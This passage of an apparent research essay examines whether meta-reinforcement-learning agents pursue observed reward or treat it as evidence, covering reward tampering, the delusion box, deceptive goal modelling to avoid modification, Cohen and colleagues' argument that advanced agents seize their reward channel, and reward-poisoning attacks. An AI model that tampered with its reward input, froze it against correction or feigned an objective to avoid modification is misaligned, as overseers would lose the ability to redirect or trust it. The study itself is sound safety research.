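The fourth condition is the weakest part of the argument. Conjecture counts a single maze as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position, if its memory starts in a random state, or if its own choices are partly random, which it admits is "somewhat pedantic". If the agent can see where it is in a maze with a fixed layout and goal, the best move from each position is always the same. A network without memory can then be optimal, so training doesn't favor an inner learner. It does so only if past experience reveals something that affects the best action and that the current observation doesn't show. Many realistic environments probably satisfy this stricter condition, since most of them hide something relevant. Even then, the argument supports only the claim that the network adapts, not that it runs a general learning algorithm.

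### Rewards unlike those in training

Demski used the weather to show how gradual the difference can be. A predictor may have learned a simple fact about the weather, such as that rain always lasts two days. If rain instead becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, the predictor's forecasts improve as the rainy spell goes on. This looks like learning, even though the predictor is still applying a fixed model. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good model has to cover so many possibilities that it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. Before that point, the predictor may only be identifying the current task among those it already knows.

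One hypothesis about early RL-squared agents, described by Moeini and colleagues, is that the network identifies the training tasks that most resemble the new one and acts as if it were in one of those. Alver and Precup discuss an experiment that fits this view. Jan Humplik and colleagues gave an RL-squared agent the output of a separate network that estimated the belief about the current task. The agent's final behaviour didn't change, presumably because its memory already held that information.

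A network that can only locate known tasks should behave differently from one that runs a general learning algorithm when the reward function is unlike any in training. The first has no suitable response, whereas the second would try something else once its usual behaviour stopped earning reward.

Alver and Precup collected several reports of failure. In one, an RL-squared agent trained to make a simulated ant robot walk forwards could not make it walk in the opposite direction. On Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, RL-squared did poorly even on the simplest version. On Alchemy, a benchmark whose hidden rules change between trials, a similar agent did about as well as a random policy unless it received the task's identity during training.

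Only some of these failures bear on the question. Outer training never rewarded the ant for walking backwards, so the agent had no incentive to make its direction depend on reward. The result shows that this agent had not learned a general procedure, but it is weak evidence about an agent trained on many directions. Alver and Precup explain the Meta-World result by noting that the agent had not trained on the test tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because RL-squared agents do well on bandits and mazes they have never seen. Success depends on how far the new tasks are from the training distribution. Alver and Precup attribute the failure on Alchemy to the complexity of the benchmark, which kept the agent from forming accurate beliefs about the task. If they are right, that agent failed to learn its training problem, rather than failing to generalise from it.

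A more controlled test used a bandit whose reward was mostly on odd-numbered arms in training and mostly on even-numbered arms at test. Algorithm Distillation adapted to the change, but RL-squared did not. Moeini and colleagues call Algorithm Distillation's success on such bandits the first remarkable case of generalisation beyond the training distribution in this field. It is good evidence that a network can run a learning algorithm in the strict sense, at least for bandits. But this network learned by imitating a learning algorithm rather than by maximising reward.

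RL-squared's failure on the same test is somewhat surprising, because even-numbered arms had held the reward in 5% of the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian agent would start with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the odd arms but would come to favour the even arms after enough disappointing pulls. If each such pull were nine times as likely when an even arm held the reward, two would be enough, since 9 × 9 = 81, which is more than 19. The trained agent had apparently not learned to handle the rare case.

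*Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, contains a proof that may explain why. An agent sees a context, either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), which gives the rewards for two actions, and then chooses one. Its policy has weights on the context and a separate bias for each action. The proof shows that a basic policy gradient method learns to follow the context if the two contexts are sufficiently balanced in training. If one is too common, the method learns a fixed preference for an action and generalises poorly to other mixtures of contexts.

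If the first context appears 95% of the time, always taking the first action earns an average of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. Following the context perfectly earns 0.60, so the agent gains almost nothing by learning to do it. The agent in this example sees the context directly, while an RL-squared agent has to infer the task from its rewards, which makes the better strategy even harder to find. More balanced training might therefore have let RL-squared pass the test with the odd and even arms, but the test would then have differed less from training.

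Recent agents generalise further than early ones. According to Moeini and colleagues, performance beyond the training distribution improves with larger models, longer training and more varied experience, but the reason is still an open problem. One of their examples is the Adaptive Agent, but it receives an encoding of its goal, so it doesn't have to work out an unfamiliar reward function from the rewards.

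Tests on "unseen" tasks often use reward functions of the same form as those in training. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the field's aim as a single policy that adapts to previously unseen tasks, whose reward functions it doesn't know at the start. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), one test uses a dark room with 100 possible goals, 80 for training and 20 for testing. Another uses a simulated robot that has to match a target speed, with 35 speeds for training and 5 for testing. The reward functions in testing are new, but they differ from the training ones only in the goal position or target speed. A network that has learned to return to where the reward appeared can handle a new goal position and still fail when the reward is for visiting two places in order.

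Agents still struggle with larger changes. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The agents failed to adapt to test layouts that looked similar to the training layouts but required them to divide the work differently. Giving them a longer history did not consistently improve their results with unseen partners. The paper concludes that they rely heavily on memorised features of the training layouts. It changed the layouts and partners rather than the reward function, so it is only indirect evidence about new rewards, but it suggests that in-context agents trained with recent methods can still depend on recognising familiar situations.

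The evidence so far supports the claim that RL-squared adapts within a family of tasks, but not that it runs a learning algorithm that works on new kinds of reward function. Failure outside the family doesn't rule out a narrower learning algorithm, since a learner with strong expectations can do badly when those expectations are wrong.

### Evidence of search

Conjecture argues that large RL-squared agents will probably learn to plan, but it calls the existing evidence weak. Some agents behave as if they plan, and the human prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with planning, may work somewhat like an RL-squared system. Conjecture finds a theoretical argument more convincing. It is based on a formula from the work of Ortega and colleagues, which for a finite set of tasks reads

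P(a | H) = Σ_M P(a | M, H) · P(M | H)

Here H is the history so far, M is a possible task, and P(a | M, H) is the probability that a is the best action if M is the current task. An agent could approximate the sum through a process resembling planning, in which it imagines a few likely tasks, works out the best action in each, and chooses the action that does best overall.

Taken literally, the formula describes Thompson sampling rather than the policy that RL-squared training favours. If arm 1 is the good arm with probability 0.9, the formula makes the agent pull it 90% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. An agent that always pulls arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.82. Conjecture's broader point still holds, because the return-maximising policy also depends on an average over possible tasks. But a network can learn the result of this averaging without doing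 it at decision time. Conjecture acknowledges this, saying that heuristics might approximate the whole expression at once.

Alver and Precup's control agent, RL¹, behaved much like RL-squared, even though they describe it as having no means of implementing a learning algorithm. RL¹ received the task's identity after the first episode, so the comparison does not cover how an agent discovers the task. But once the task is known, explaining what either agent does in a two-lever bandit or a short corridor requires neither a learning algorithm nor a search.

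To confirm that a network is searching, researchers would have to find signs inside it that it evaluates several possible actions or plans, then show that changing those evaluations changes its choice. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is difficult for recurrent agents. Their memory states make sense only as part of a coherent sequence of experience, so researchers can't test them with arbitrary inputs. Most tools for analysing such states come from language processing and are poorly suited to tracing the links between the environment, the agent's memory and its behaviour. Experiments on RL-squared have mostly measured its scores, its choices and the information in its memory, and a network that doesn't search could produce the same results.

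## Is reading reward the same as pursuing it?

A network can depend on observed reward for every choice without searching or planning, so the evidence on search doesn't settle how the agent uses that reward. Suppose a bandit machine drops coins into a tray and displays the number of coins from each pull. The network receives the displayed number, dₜ, but can't see the tray. The displayed number is the observed reward, and the number of coins dropped, pₜ, is the payoff. Outer training scores the agent by its coins, so during training the payoff is also the training reward. The display is always accurate during training, so dₜ = pₜ at every step.

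### Three accounts of the same behaviour

An agent that plays this machine well could work in at least three ways:

- A rule agent has a fixed response to the reading, such as repeating a choice after a 1 and switching after a 0. The rule may use a tally of past readings, but nothing in the network estimates what an action will pay.
- An evidence agent uses past readings to work out which levers drop coins. It chooses the action a with the highest expected payoff, E[ Σ pₖ | H, a ], where H is the history so far and the sum covers the rest of the trial.
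- A pursuit agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reading, E[ Σ dₖ | H, a ], whatever produces the readings.

The formulas for the evidence agent and the pursuit agent differ only in that one uses d where the other uses p. If d always equals p, the two sums have the same expected value for every history and every action, so the agents make the same choices. A rule agent can match them. In the bandit with payout rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the best policy for a trial of two pulls is to repeat after a 1 and switch after a 0, and all three agents average 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32 coins. In a longer trial, the rule must be "pull the lever that is ahead in the tally", which also leads to the same choices as estimating payoffs.

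Networks that respond alike to every history in training have the same expected return, so the return can't favour one of the three accounts over the others. Training may still reach one kind of network more easily, because the gradient depends on how the weights produce a choice as well as on the choice itself. For example, learning a short rule might take fewer changes to the weights than learning to estimate payoffs. To study this kind of ambiguity, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives favour different actions.

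There may be no answer to whether a small bandit network pursues reward or only uses it as evidence. The distinction requires the network to represent the reward it receives separately from the reward it observes, and training won't push it to do so if the two never differ. The agent that read a reward of 0.2 as the position of the target lever had clearly learned more than to repeat highly rewarded actions, but it would have used that lever in the same way whether it was pursuing reward or only using it as evidence.

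### Goals in the weights and goals in the world

In the comments on his post, Hubinger distinguishes two ways a learned optimiser could acquire a goal. In internalisation, training writes the goal into the weights. In modelling, the network builds a model of its environment, and training makes the network's objective point to something in that model. A robot that has internalised the goal of reaching red blocks keeps looking for them whatever its operator wants, whereas a robot whose objective points to what its operator wants reached changes its target when the operator does.

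Modelling can be corrigible or deceptive. In the corrigible version, the agent's objective is whatever the pointer picks out. In the deceptive version, the agent has a different objective and pursues the one in its model only to avoid being modified or replaced.

A commenter objected that every goal is both represented inside the agent and about something outside it. That is true, but the distinction still has a practical meaning, which is whether the agent's behaviour changes when the thing outside changes. The three accounts fit into it as follows:

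- The rule agent falls outside the distinction, because it has no objective to store or to point anywhere.
- The evidence agent can fall on either side. If its stored goal is to collect coins, the display only helps it find them. If its goal is to achieve whatever the current task pays for, the goal is referenced, and the display helps it find out what that is.
- The pursuit agent has a referenced goal, and the thing it refers to is the reward input.

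Hubinger predicts that if someone changes the observed reward after training, an agent that relies purely on modelling will optimise the new reward and fail at the old one, while an agent that has purely internalised its goal should either keep optimising the old reward or do badly at both. This prediction seems to leave out an agent that has a stored goal and treats the displayed reward as evidence about it. That agent would also follow a changed display if it had never had reason to doubt the display.

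### A lever that only moves the display

Suppose someone adds a new lever, C, after training. Its display always shows 1, but it never drops a coin. The agent has already learned about lever A, which drops a coin 60% of the time and has an accurate display. The agent tries C once and observes a 1.

The rule agent repeats C because the last reading was 1. The pursuit agent estimates how often C will show a 1. If it initially considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate is now 2/3, which is higher than A's 0.6, so it also repeats C. The evidence agent makes the same calculation about coins, because in its experience a reading of 1 has always meant a coin. After n readings of 1 in a row, both estimates are (n + 1)/(n + 2), so each further pull strengthens the preference for C. Watching an agent pull C hundreds of times for no coins therefore wouldn't show whether it aims at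 coins or at readings.

The evidence agent behaves differently only if it gives some probability to a false display. Say it starts with a 1% probability that C is faulty, always showing 1 and paying nothing. If C is honest and its payout rate is unknown, the chance of n readings of 1 in a row is 1/(n + 1), so a long perfect run is evidence of a fault. The expected payoff of the next pull is then

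0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01(n + 1)) · (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where the first factor is the probability that the display is honest. The result is 0.65 after one reading, so the agent at first prefers C. It rises to about 0.83 after nine readings and then falls. After 63 readings it drops below 0.6, and an agent that compares only the next pull goes back to A. The same 63 readings make the pursuit agent more confident in C than ever.

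A small network has few ways to acquire that 1% doubt. Outer training can supply it by including some tasks with false displays and scoring the agent by the coins. But a pursuit agent scores lower than an evidence agent on those tasks, so the same training also selects against pursuit. An agent with broad knowledge from other training could know about faulty displays before it was ever scored on one, so its response would be better evidence of whether it pursues reward.

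The table gives the predictions for the 0.9/0.1 bandit. In all three cases the agent trained only with accurate readings. In the last column it has learned from another source that the readings are now false.

| Agent | Inverted reading, with no sign of it | Missing reading | Reading known to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Mostly picks the worse lever | Gives whatever response it has to a blank input | Responds as usual, unless the rule covers the warning |
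| Evidence | Mostly picks the worse lever | Relies on its prior and any other clues | Ignores the readings, or reverses them if it knows they are inverted |
| Pursuit | Mostly picks the worse lever, which now shows more 1s | Has no basis for choosing, unless some action might restore the readings | Still picks the lever that shows more 1s |

Inverting the reward reading lowers the expected reward of the second pull from 0.82 to 0.18 under every account. The predictions for a missing reading depend on how the designer codes it. If a blank enters the network as 0, it looks the same as a pull that earned no reward, and all three agents average 0.5 per pull.

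Only the last column distinguishes an evidence agent from a pursuit agent, and even there a rule agent may look like a pursuit agent. To tell those two apart, a test must offer an action that the agent has never tried but could predict would raise the reward reading. A pursuit agent would take that action, but a rule agent would have no learned response to it.

### Agents that maximise reward by definition

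Theorists have avoided this ambiguity by studying agents that pursue observed reward by definition. The standard example is AIXI. As Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains, decision theory already gives the best action for an agent that knows its environment. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it uses a weighted mixture of all computable environments, in which simpler ones have more weight. In a slightly simplified form, the value of a history h is

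v(h) = u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o)

where u(h) is the reward in the latest observation and ρ(o | h, a) is the probability of observing o next after action a. Each environment is a computer program, and its weight before any observations is 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the weight. The calculation extends up to some horizon.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment.

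AIXI's formula closely resembles the Bayes-optimal policy for RL-squared, with all computable environments in place of the training tasks. This matters because AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment, including those where an action changes the reward input directly. A training set of bandits that don't allow this gives such environments zero probability, so its Bayes-optimal policy doesn't specify how to act in them.

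Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out what an agent like AIXI would do with direct control of its inputs. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that it has such a box, and let r̄ be its expected reward per step without using it. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because it yields 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

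P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is two thirds for an agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step, and about 91% for one that expects 0.9. These bounds are cautious because they use the worst possible outcome for the case where the box doesn't exist.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with one that has a fixed goal, one that tries to predict its observations, and one that seeks knowledge of its environment. They argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because observations it wrote itself can't teach it about the outside world. The fixed-goal agent uses the box because its goal is a condition on its observations, which the box can fake. A goal stored in the weights therefore doesn't protect an agent from self-deception if the goal is about the agent's inputs.

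The reward-maximising agent has an advantage over the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents because it can replace only its reward and keep receiving accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau show how it would use that information in a special case where the environment can overwrite the agent's program. Once the agent has set its reward to the maximum, the only remaining threat to that reward is losing its program, so the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose sole purpose is to survive.

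According to the article *Delusion Box*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued similarly that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. A different response to wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal, is to change what the agent values. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* discusses agents whose utility depends on their model of the environment, not directly on their inputs. This proposal needs an accurate model, but the article notes that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

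### Tampering with the function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes interference in more detail. It distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind. An agent can increase the difference between the two by changing the reward function (the program that computes the reward) or by changing the information that this program receives. For example, a self-driving car changes the information when it uses a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

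Their main example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits a square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. Four agents, each optimal by its own definition, behave differently:

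- An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
- An agent that judges future results by its current reward function, and takes into account that a later change would alter its own actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that also judges by its current function but ignores the effect of later changes on its actions neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. It collects diamonds once the function changes.
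- A "direct learning" agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It ignores any source that it knows to be untrustworthy.

The first agent on this list pursues observed reward, while the direct learning agent treats feedback as fallible evidence. Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason a direct learning agent can have to influence its feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. This result assumes, among other things, that the feedback doesn't itself affect the world and carries no information about how the world works. They claim only that the agent that maximises observed reward *may* have a reason to tamper. It has none, for instance, if its reward is already maximal in every state.

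A serious difficulty with direct learning is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its data how feedback relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship in advance. Outer training in RL-squared partly avoids this. The training reward shapes how the network interprets the observed reward, so a designer who scores the agent by the coins and sometimes falsifies the display can teach it when to trust the display. This works only to the extent that the training reward is right. If the designer counts the wrong thing as a coin, the network learns to interpret its readings as evidence about that thing instead.

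Everitt and colleagues say that their analysis covers only outer alignment, which is whether the objective given to the agent is the right one. For RL-squared, the main question is instead whether a trained network adopts that objective.

### The message and what it refers to

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

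In the coin machine example, all the training data fit both the hypothesis that reward comes from coins and the hypothesis that it comes from whatever the display shows. The agent could try to test these by making the display show 1 when no coin falls. But it learns its reward only from the display, so the result will always support the display hypothesis.

From there, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent has an incentive to intervene in its own reward. The full argument that this ends in catastrophe depends on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

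1. It forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the signal itself.
4. It can test between the two hypotheses at small cost.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
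6. It can beat less capable opponents in a contest if winning is possible.

Under the last two assumptions, an incentive to interfere endangers people, because they might otherwise stop the agent or compete with it for resources. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers who wrote the paper say that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

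Critics have mostly questioned whether an agent that can think of the hypothesis about the signal would act on it. For example, a monk may predict that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuse it because it would change what he cares about. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar argument, that training an agent on reward need not make it value reward.

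One defence of the paper uses tasks much like those of RL-squared. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat reward as the sign of success, find out which actions lead to reward, and take them. Defenders call this deliberate reward optimisation, and they argue that any deeper motive makes no difference to what the agent does.

An agent can't do well on such tasks without responding to reward, as the defence argues, but this doesn't establish everything the defence claims. The description fits an evidence agent as well as a pursuit agent, and a sufficiently good stored rule might produce the same play. The motive matters once the agent has grounds to think that the displayed reward differs from the payoff, and the danger in the paper's argument lies in exactly those situations. The critics' example is also limited, because the monk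 acquired his goals without the narcotic, whereas an RL-squared agent in a bandit has had only the reward reading as a guide to what counts as success.

### What a trained network shares with these agents

RL-squared agents satisfy the first condition of the theory, because reward is part of what they observe. They also satisfy part of the assumption about learning, because outer training teaches them to give up reward for information when this earns more reward later in the trial. In the bandit experiments, they are mostly unlike the agent in the theory in other respects. No lever changes the reward input without changing the payoff. The network also has no information about how its readings arise, no hypothesis about the display to test, and nothing to gain from testing one.

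The same applies to some extent to larger agents. The Adaptive Agent acts in a rich simulated world, but the program that computes its reward lies outside that world. An agent in this position plausibly has a strong bias towards the intended explanation of its reward, contrary to the assumption that no such bias exists. To an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler explanation than "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer that simulates chess". An agent that acts in the physical world would have to model things like computers anyway, so the memory-cell explanation would add less complexity to its model.

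The most important condition is that the agent selects its actions by expected reward. AIXI meets this condition by definition, but no experiment described so far has shown that an RL-squared network does. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) expect agents to come closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning as they become more intelligent, but caution against over-interpreting Bayesian results for practical agents, since neural networks update imperfectly. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) likewise raises the possibility that systems far more capable than those of its time could seize control of their reward.

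### Redirection and interference

An agent that responds to observed reward creates two risks. One is redirection, where someone else changes the reward input and the agent's behaviour changes with it. The other is interference, where the agent itself changes the input.

Inverting the reward reading is enough to make a rule agent, a trusting evidence agent or a pursuit agent prefer the worse lever. Whoever controls the reading therefore has considerable control over the agent, within the range of behaviour it learned in training. An operator could use this to correct the agent without retraining it. An attacker could use it too, and a broken sensor could redirect the agent by accident.

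*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that human preferences are too complex to write down, and that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe when capabilities are sufficiently advanced. This worry may still apply to a pursuit agent that can be corrected, because the agent has a fixed objective, which is to raise the reading. The operator can change which actions raise the reading, as long as the agent has no better way of raising it by itself.

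Deliberate interference also requires an action that affects the input, a way to predict the effect, and enough time to benefit. Suppose a pursuit agent's best lever shows a 1 on 90% of pulls. The agent could instead use c unrewarded pulls to fix the display at 1 for the rest of the trial. With n pulls left, interference gives a total reading of n − c and the lever gives an average of 0.9n, so interference is worthwhile only if n is greater than 10c. If fixing the display takes two pulls, the agent needs more than 20 pulls left. This dependence on remaining time is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, making the agent care only about the near future, as one of several possible remedies. In RL-squared, the end of the trial already sets such a limit, but lengthening trials to improve adaptation relaxes it.

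If a pursuit agent froze the display, the operator could no longer redirect the agent, because new rewards would not reach it. A trusting evidence agent that knew how this action affected the reading would do the same, believing it was earning coins. An evidence agent that knows the display can be wrong would instead have an incentive to keep it accurate or repair it. That incentive could still lead to harm, as Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent eager for information about its task might forcefully interrogate the user.

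Interference during outer training is a separate problem, because the agent doesn't have to intend it. If an action inflates the observed reward, and the designer uses that inflated number for the weight update, the policy gradient makes the action more likely under all three accounts. A rule agent could learn the habit without representing reward. The designer can remove this reinforcement by computing the training reward from a separate copy that the agent can't affect, because an agent that uses pulls to change the display then loses the coins those pulls could have earned.

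## What happens when the observed reward is altered?

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger proposed an experiment called "reward side-channels" to test how an agent uses the reward it observes. A researcher would train an agent that observes its previous reward, change that reward at test time, and measure how far the agent switches from optimising the original reward to optimising the new one. Hubinger recommended using an LSTM or a transformer so that the agent can keep track of its return over several steps.

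The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never receives the reward, so altering the displayed reward can't affect it, and its score measures how well an agent can do without that input. The other sees the next reward for each available action in advance, so it can choose the action with the largest number without memory or inference. If this agent follows an altered display but the agent that sees only its previous reward does not, the latter may have learned to infer little from past rewards, which is a more mundane explanation than a goal stored in its weights.

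Hubinger also suggests adding noise to the observed reward, or replacing it with some function of the reward, such as the output of a randomly initialised neural network. Replacing the reward is informative if the function is already in place during training. Suppose the display shows 0.3 after a coin and 0.7 after no coin. Outer training that scores the agent by its coins will teach it to return to levers that show 0.3. It will then choose actions that lower the number on its display, so it can't be aiming at a high reading, though it could still be aiming at the particular reading 0.3.

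Nobody seems to have published the experiment as Hubinger stated it. *questions 02.20.25* (2025), a page of personal research notes, still lists it as a project idea, copying out the proposal under the label "optimizing the map or the territory".

### Inverting the display in the two-pull bandit

The two-pull bandit is simple enough that we can calculate what would happen in the test. One lever pays a coin 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent chooses only the second pull. At test time, the display shows 1 when no coin falls and 0 when one does. The table gives the expected results of the second pull for fully trained agents.

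| What the agent receives | Training tasks | Payoff, accurate display | Payoff, inverted display | Reading, inverted display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous reward | Good lever varies | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Previous reward | Lever 1 always good | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No reward | Good lever varies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Next reward of each lever | Good lever varies | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

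The agent in the top row picks the lever that the display favours, which is now the worse lever nine times in ten. It earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in coins, while the display shows 0.82. The agent trained on the fixed task takes lever 1 whatever the display shows. The last row assumes that the levers pay independently. With an accurate display, the agent in that row misses a coin only when neither lever pays, and with an inverted display it gets a coin only when both pay.

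Both agents use the same formula, σ(c + wx). The agent in the top row has a large weight w on the evidence, and the agent trained on the fixed task has a large fixed preference c. The formula contains no estimate of future reward and nothing one would normally call a goal. Yet according to Hubinger's prediction, the first agent has a goal that refers to something in its environment, and the second has a goal stored in its weights. A rule agent can therefore produce the result that Hubinger calls "the interesting case".

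The agent also cannot detect that the display is inverted. When lever 1 is good, an inverted display shows a 1 on 10% of lever 1's pulls and 90% of lever 2's, exactly as an accurate display does when lever 2 is good. The agent has met every such history in training, with the same probabilities, so it responds as it did then.

So the test measures how much the agent's choices depend on the reward input. A fall from 0.82 to 0.18 rules out a policy that ignores the input, but it doesn't distinguish between the three accounts. The unchanged 0.90 is also hard to interpret, because a pursuit agent that had learned in training that lever 1 nearly always shows a 1 would keep choosing that lever after a single bad reading. A longer trial would be needed to show whether it ever stops.

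Noise gives a graded version of the test. If the display shows the wrong value with probability f, the first outcome points to the good lever with probability 0.9 − 0.8f, and the agent in the top row earns

0.82 − 0.64f

This is 0.76 when one reading in ten is wrong and 0.50 when half are. Noise has a different effect if it is present during training. If the display is accurate, the best policy ignores a single reading once the same lever is good in more than 90% of trials. If a fraction f of the readings are wrong, that threshold falls to 0.9 − 0.8f, or 70% when a quarter are wrong. An agent that ignores an altered display may just have learned that displays are unreliable.

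A delayed reading is useless in a two-pull trial if it arrives after the second pull. In a longer trial, an agent trained without delays would attribute each late reading to the lever it has just pulled. This does no harm while the agent keeps pulling the same lever, but it misleads the agent just after a switch, when it is exploring.

We can tell whether the agent uses the displayed reward as evidence or pursues it only if the agent knows the display is false. A bandit network has no obvious way to find this out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does something roughly equivalent with language models by changing what a model believes its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards.

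### Simulated dopamine

The closest published experiment to Hubinger's comes from neuroscience. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018), which shares several authors with the 2016 work on deep meta-RL, proposes a theory of how the brain learns from reward. On the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine signals reward prediction errors, which resemble TD errors and strengthen or weaken connections between neurons. The theory treats this process as outer training. Over many tasks, dopamine tunes a recurrent network centred on the prefrontal cortex, and that network then adapts to each new task through its activity alone.

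To support the theory, they trained LSTM agents on tasks from six lines of research on humans and animals, and froze the weights before testing. In five of the simulations, they compared the agent's normal behaviour and internal signals with the biological findings. In one of these, payout rates changed during the trial, and the agent adjusted how fast it learned much as people do.

Another of these simulations is relevant to the rule account. In it, only one of two targets gives reward at any time, and the two sometimes swap roles. After the reward for one target changed, the agent's prediction error for the other changed immediately, before the agent had any new experience of that other target. The network as a whole must therefore estimate future reward, which a rule that only repeats or switches choices does not do. However, the outer training algorithm requires the network to produce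 such an estimate as a separate output, and the agent's choices need not depend on it.

The sixth simulation alters the signal. It copies an experiment in which rats chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and a lever with a large, uncertain one. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as a lever delivered food, the rats chose that lever less often from then on. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever had delivered no food, the rats chose it more often.

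In the simulated version, the safe lever always gives a reward of 1. The risky lever gives a reward of 4 with a probability of 0.125 or 0.5, fixed for the whole trial. The agent makes five forced pulls of each lever and then 20 free ones. Wang and Kurth-Nelson split the agent into two LSTMs with 48 units each. The critic receives the observation, the last action and the last reward, and estimates the expected return. The actor, which chooses the levers, receives the observation, the last action and the prediction error, but not the reward.

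They trained this agent on about 66,700 trials with accurate errors, then froze the weights and altered the errors that reached the actor. Subtracting 4 from the error after a win of 4 gives the same error as no win, so each change amounts to a false reward. The table expresses the changes as the average reward that each lever would appear to give.

| Condition | Change to the error | Risky lever, win probability 0.125 | Risky lever, win probability 0.5 | Safe lever |
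|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Block risky wins | −4 after a win | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Block safe rewards | −1 after each reward | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Block risky losses | +1 after a loss | 1.375 | 2.5 | 1 |

Blocking the rewards from a lever shifted the agent's preference away from it, and making the risky lever's losses look better shifted its preference towards that lever. The rats' preferences had shifted in much the same way. The paper shows the size of the agent's shifts only in plots. Since the network's weights were frozen, the shifts must have come from its activity. The standard account would instead explain the rats' behaviour by changes in the connections between their neurons.

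Like the side-channel test, this experiment changed a reward-related input while keeping the weights frozen and the real payoffs the same. But the actor received an error instead of a reward, and the critic still received the true rewards, so the real payoffs still affected its expectations and, through them, the errors. The result shows that the actor uses its reward-related input. It doesn't distinguish between the three accounts, because they all predict a move away from a lever that seems to have stopped giving rewards.

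Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave the actor reward prediction errors as input to show that dopamine could carry reward information as well as drive weight changes. They note that any input that reliably correlates with reward, such as the taste of juice, would also work. This complicates Hubinger's test, because an agent that can also taste the juice has a second source of reward information and may behave as before when someone alters its reward input.

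### Poisoned rewards

False rewards harm most RL agents during training, since the finished policy doesn't read reward. An agent that adapts in context stays vulnerable after its weights are frozen because it still reads reward. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) studied this weakness and tried to remove it through training.

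They started from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns by supervised training to predict the best action in a task from a record of actions and rewards. An oracle that knows the task supplies the correct answer. Like Algorithm Distillation, DPT has an observed reward but no training reward. In use, it chooses actions and adds each result to its context.

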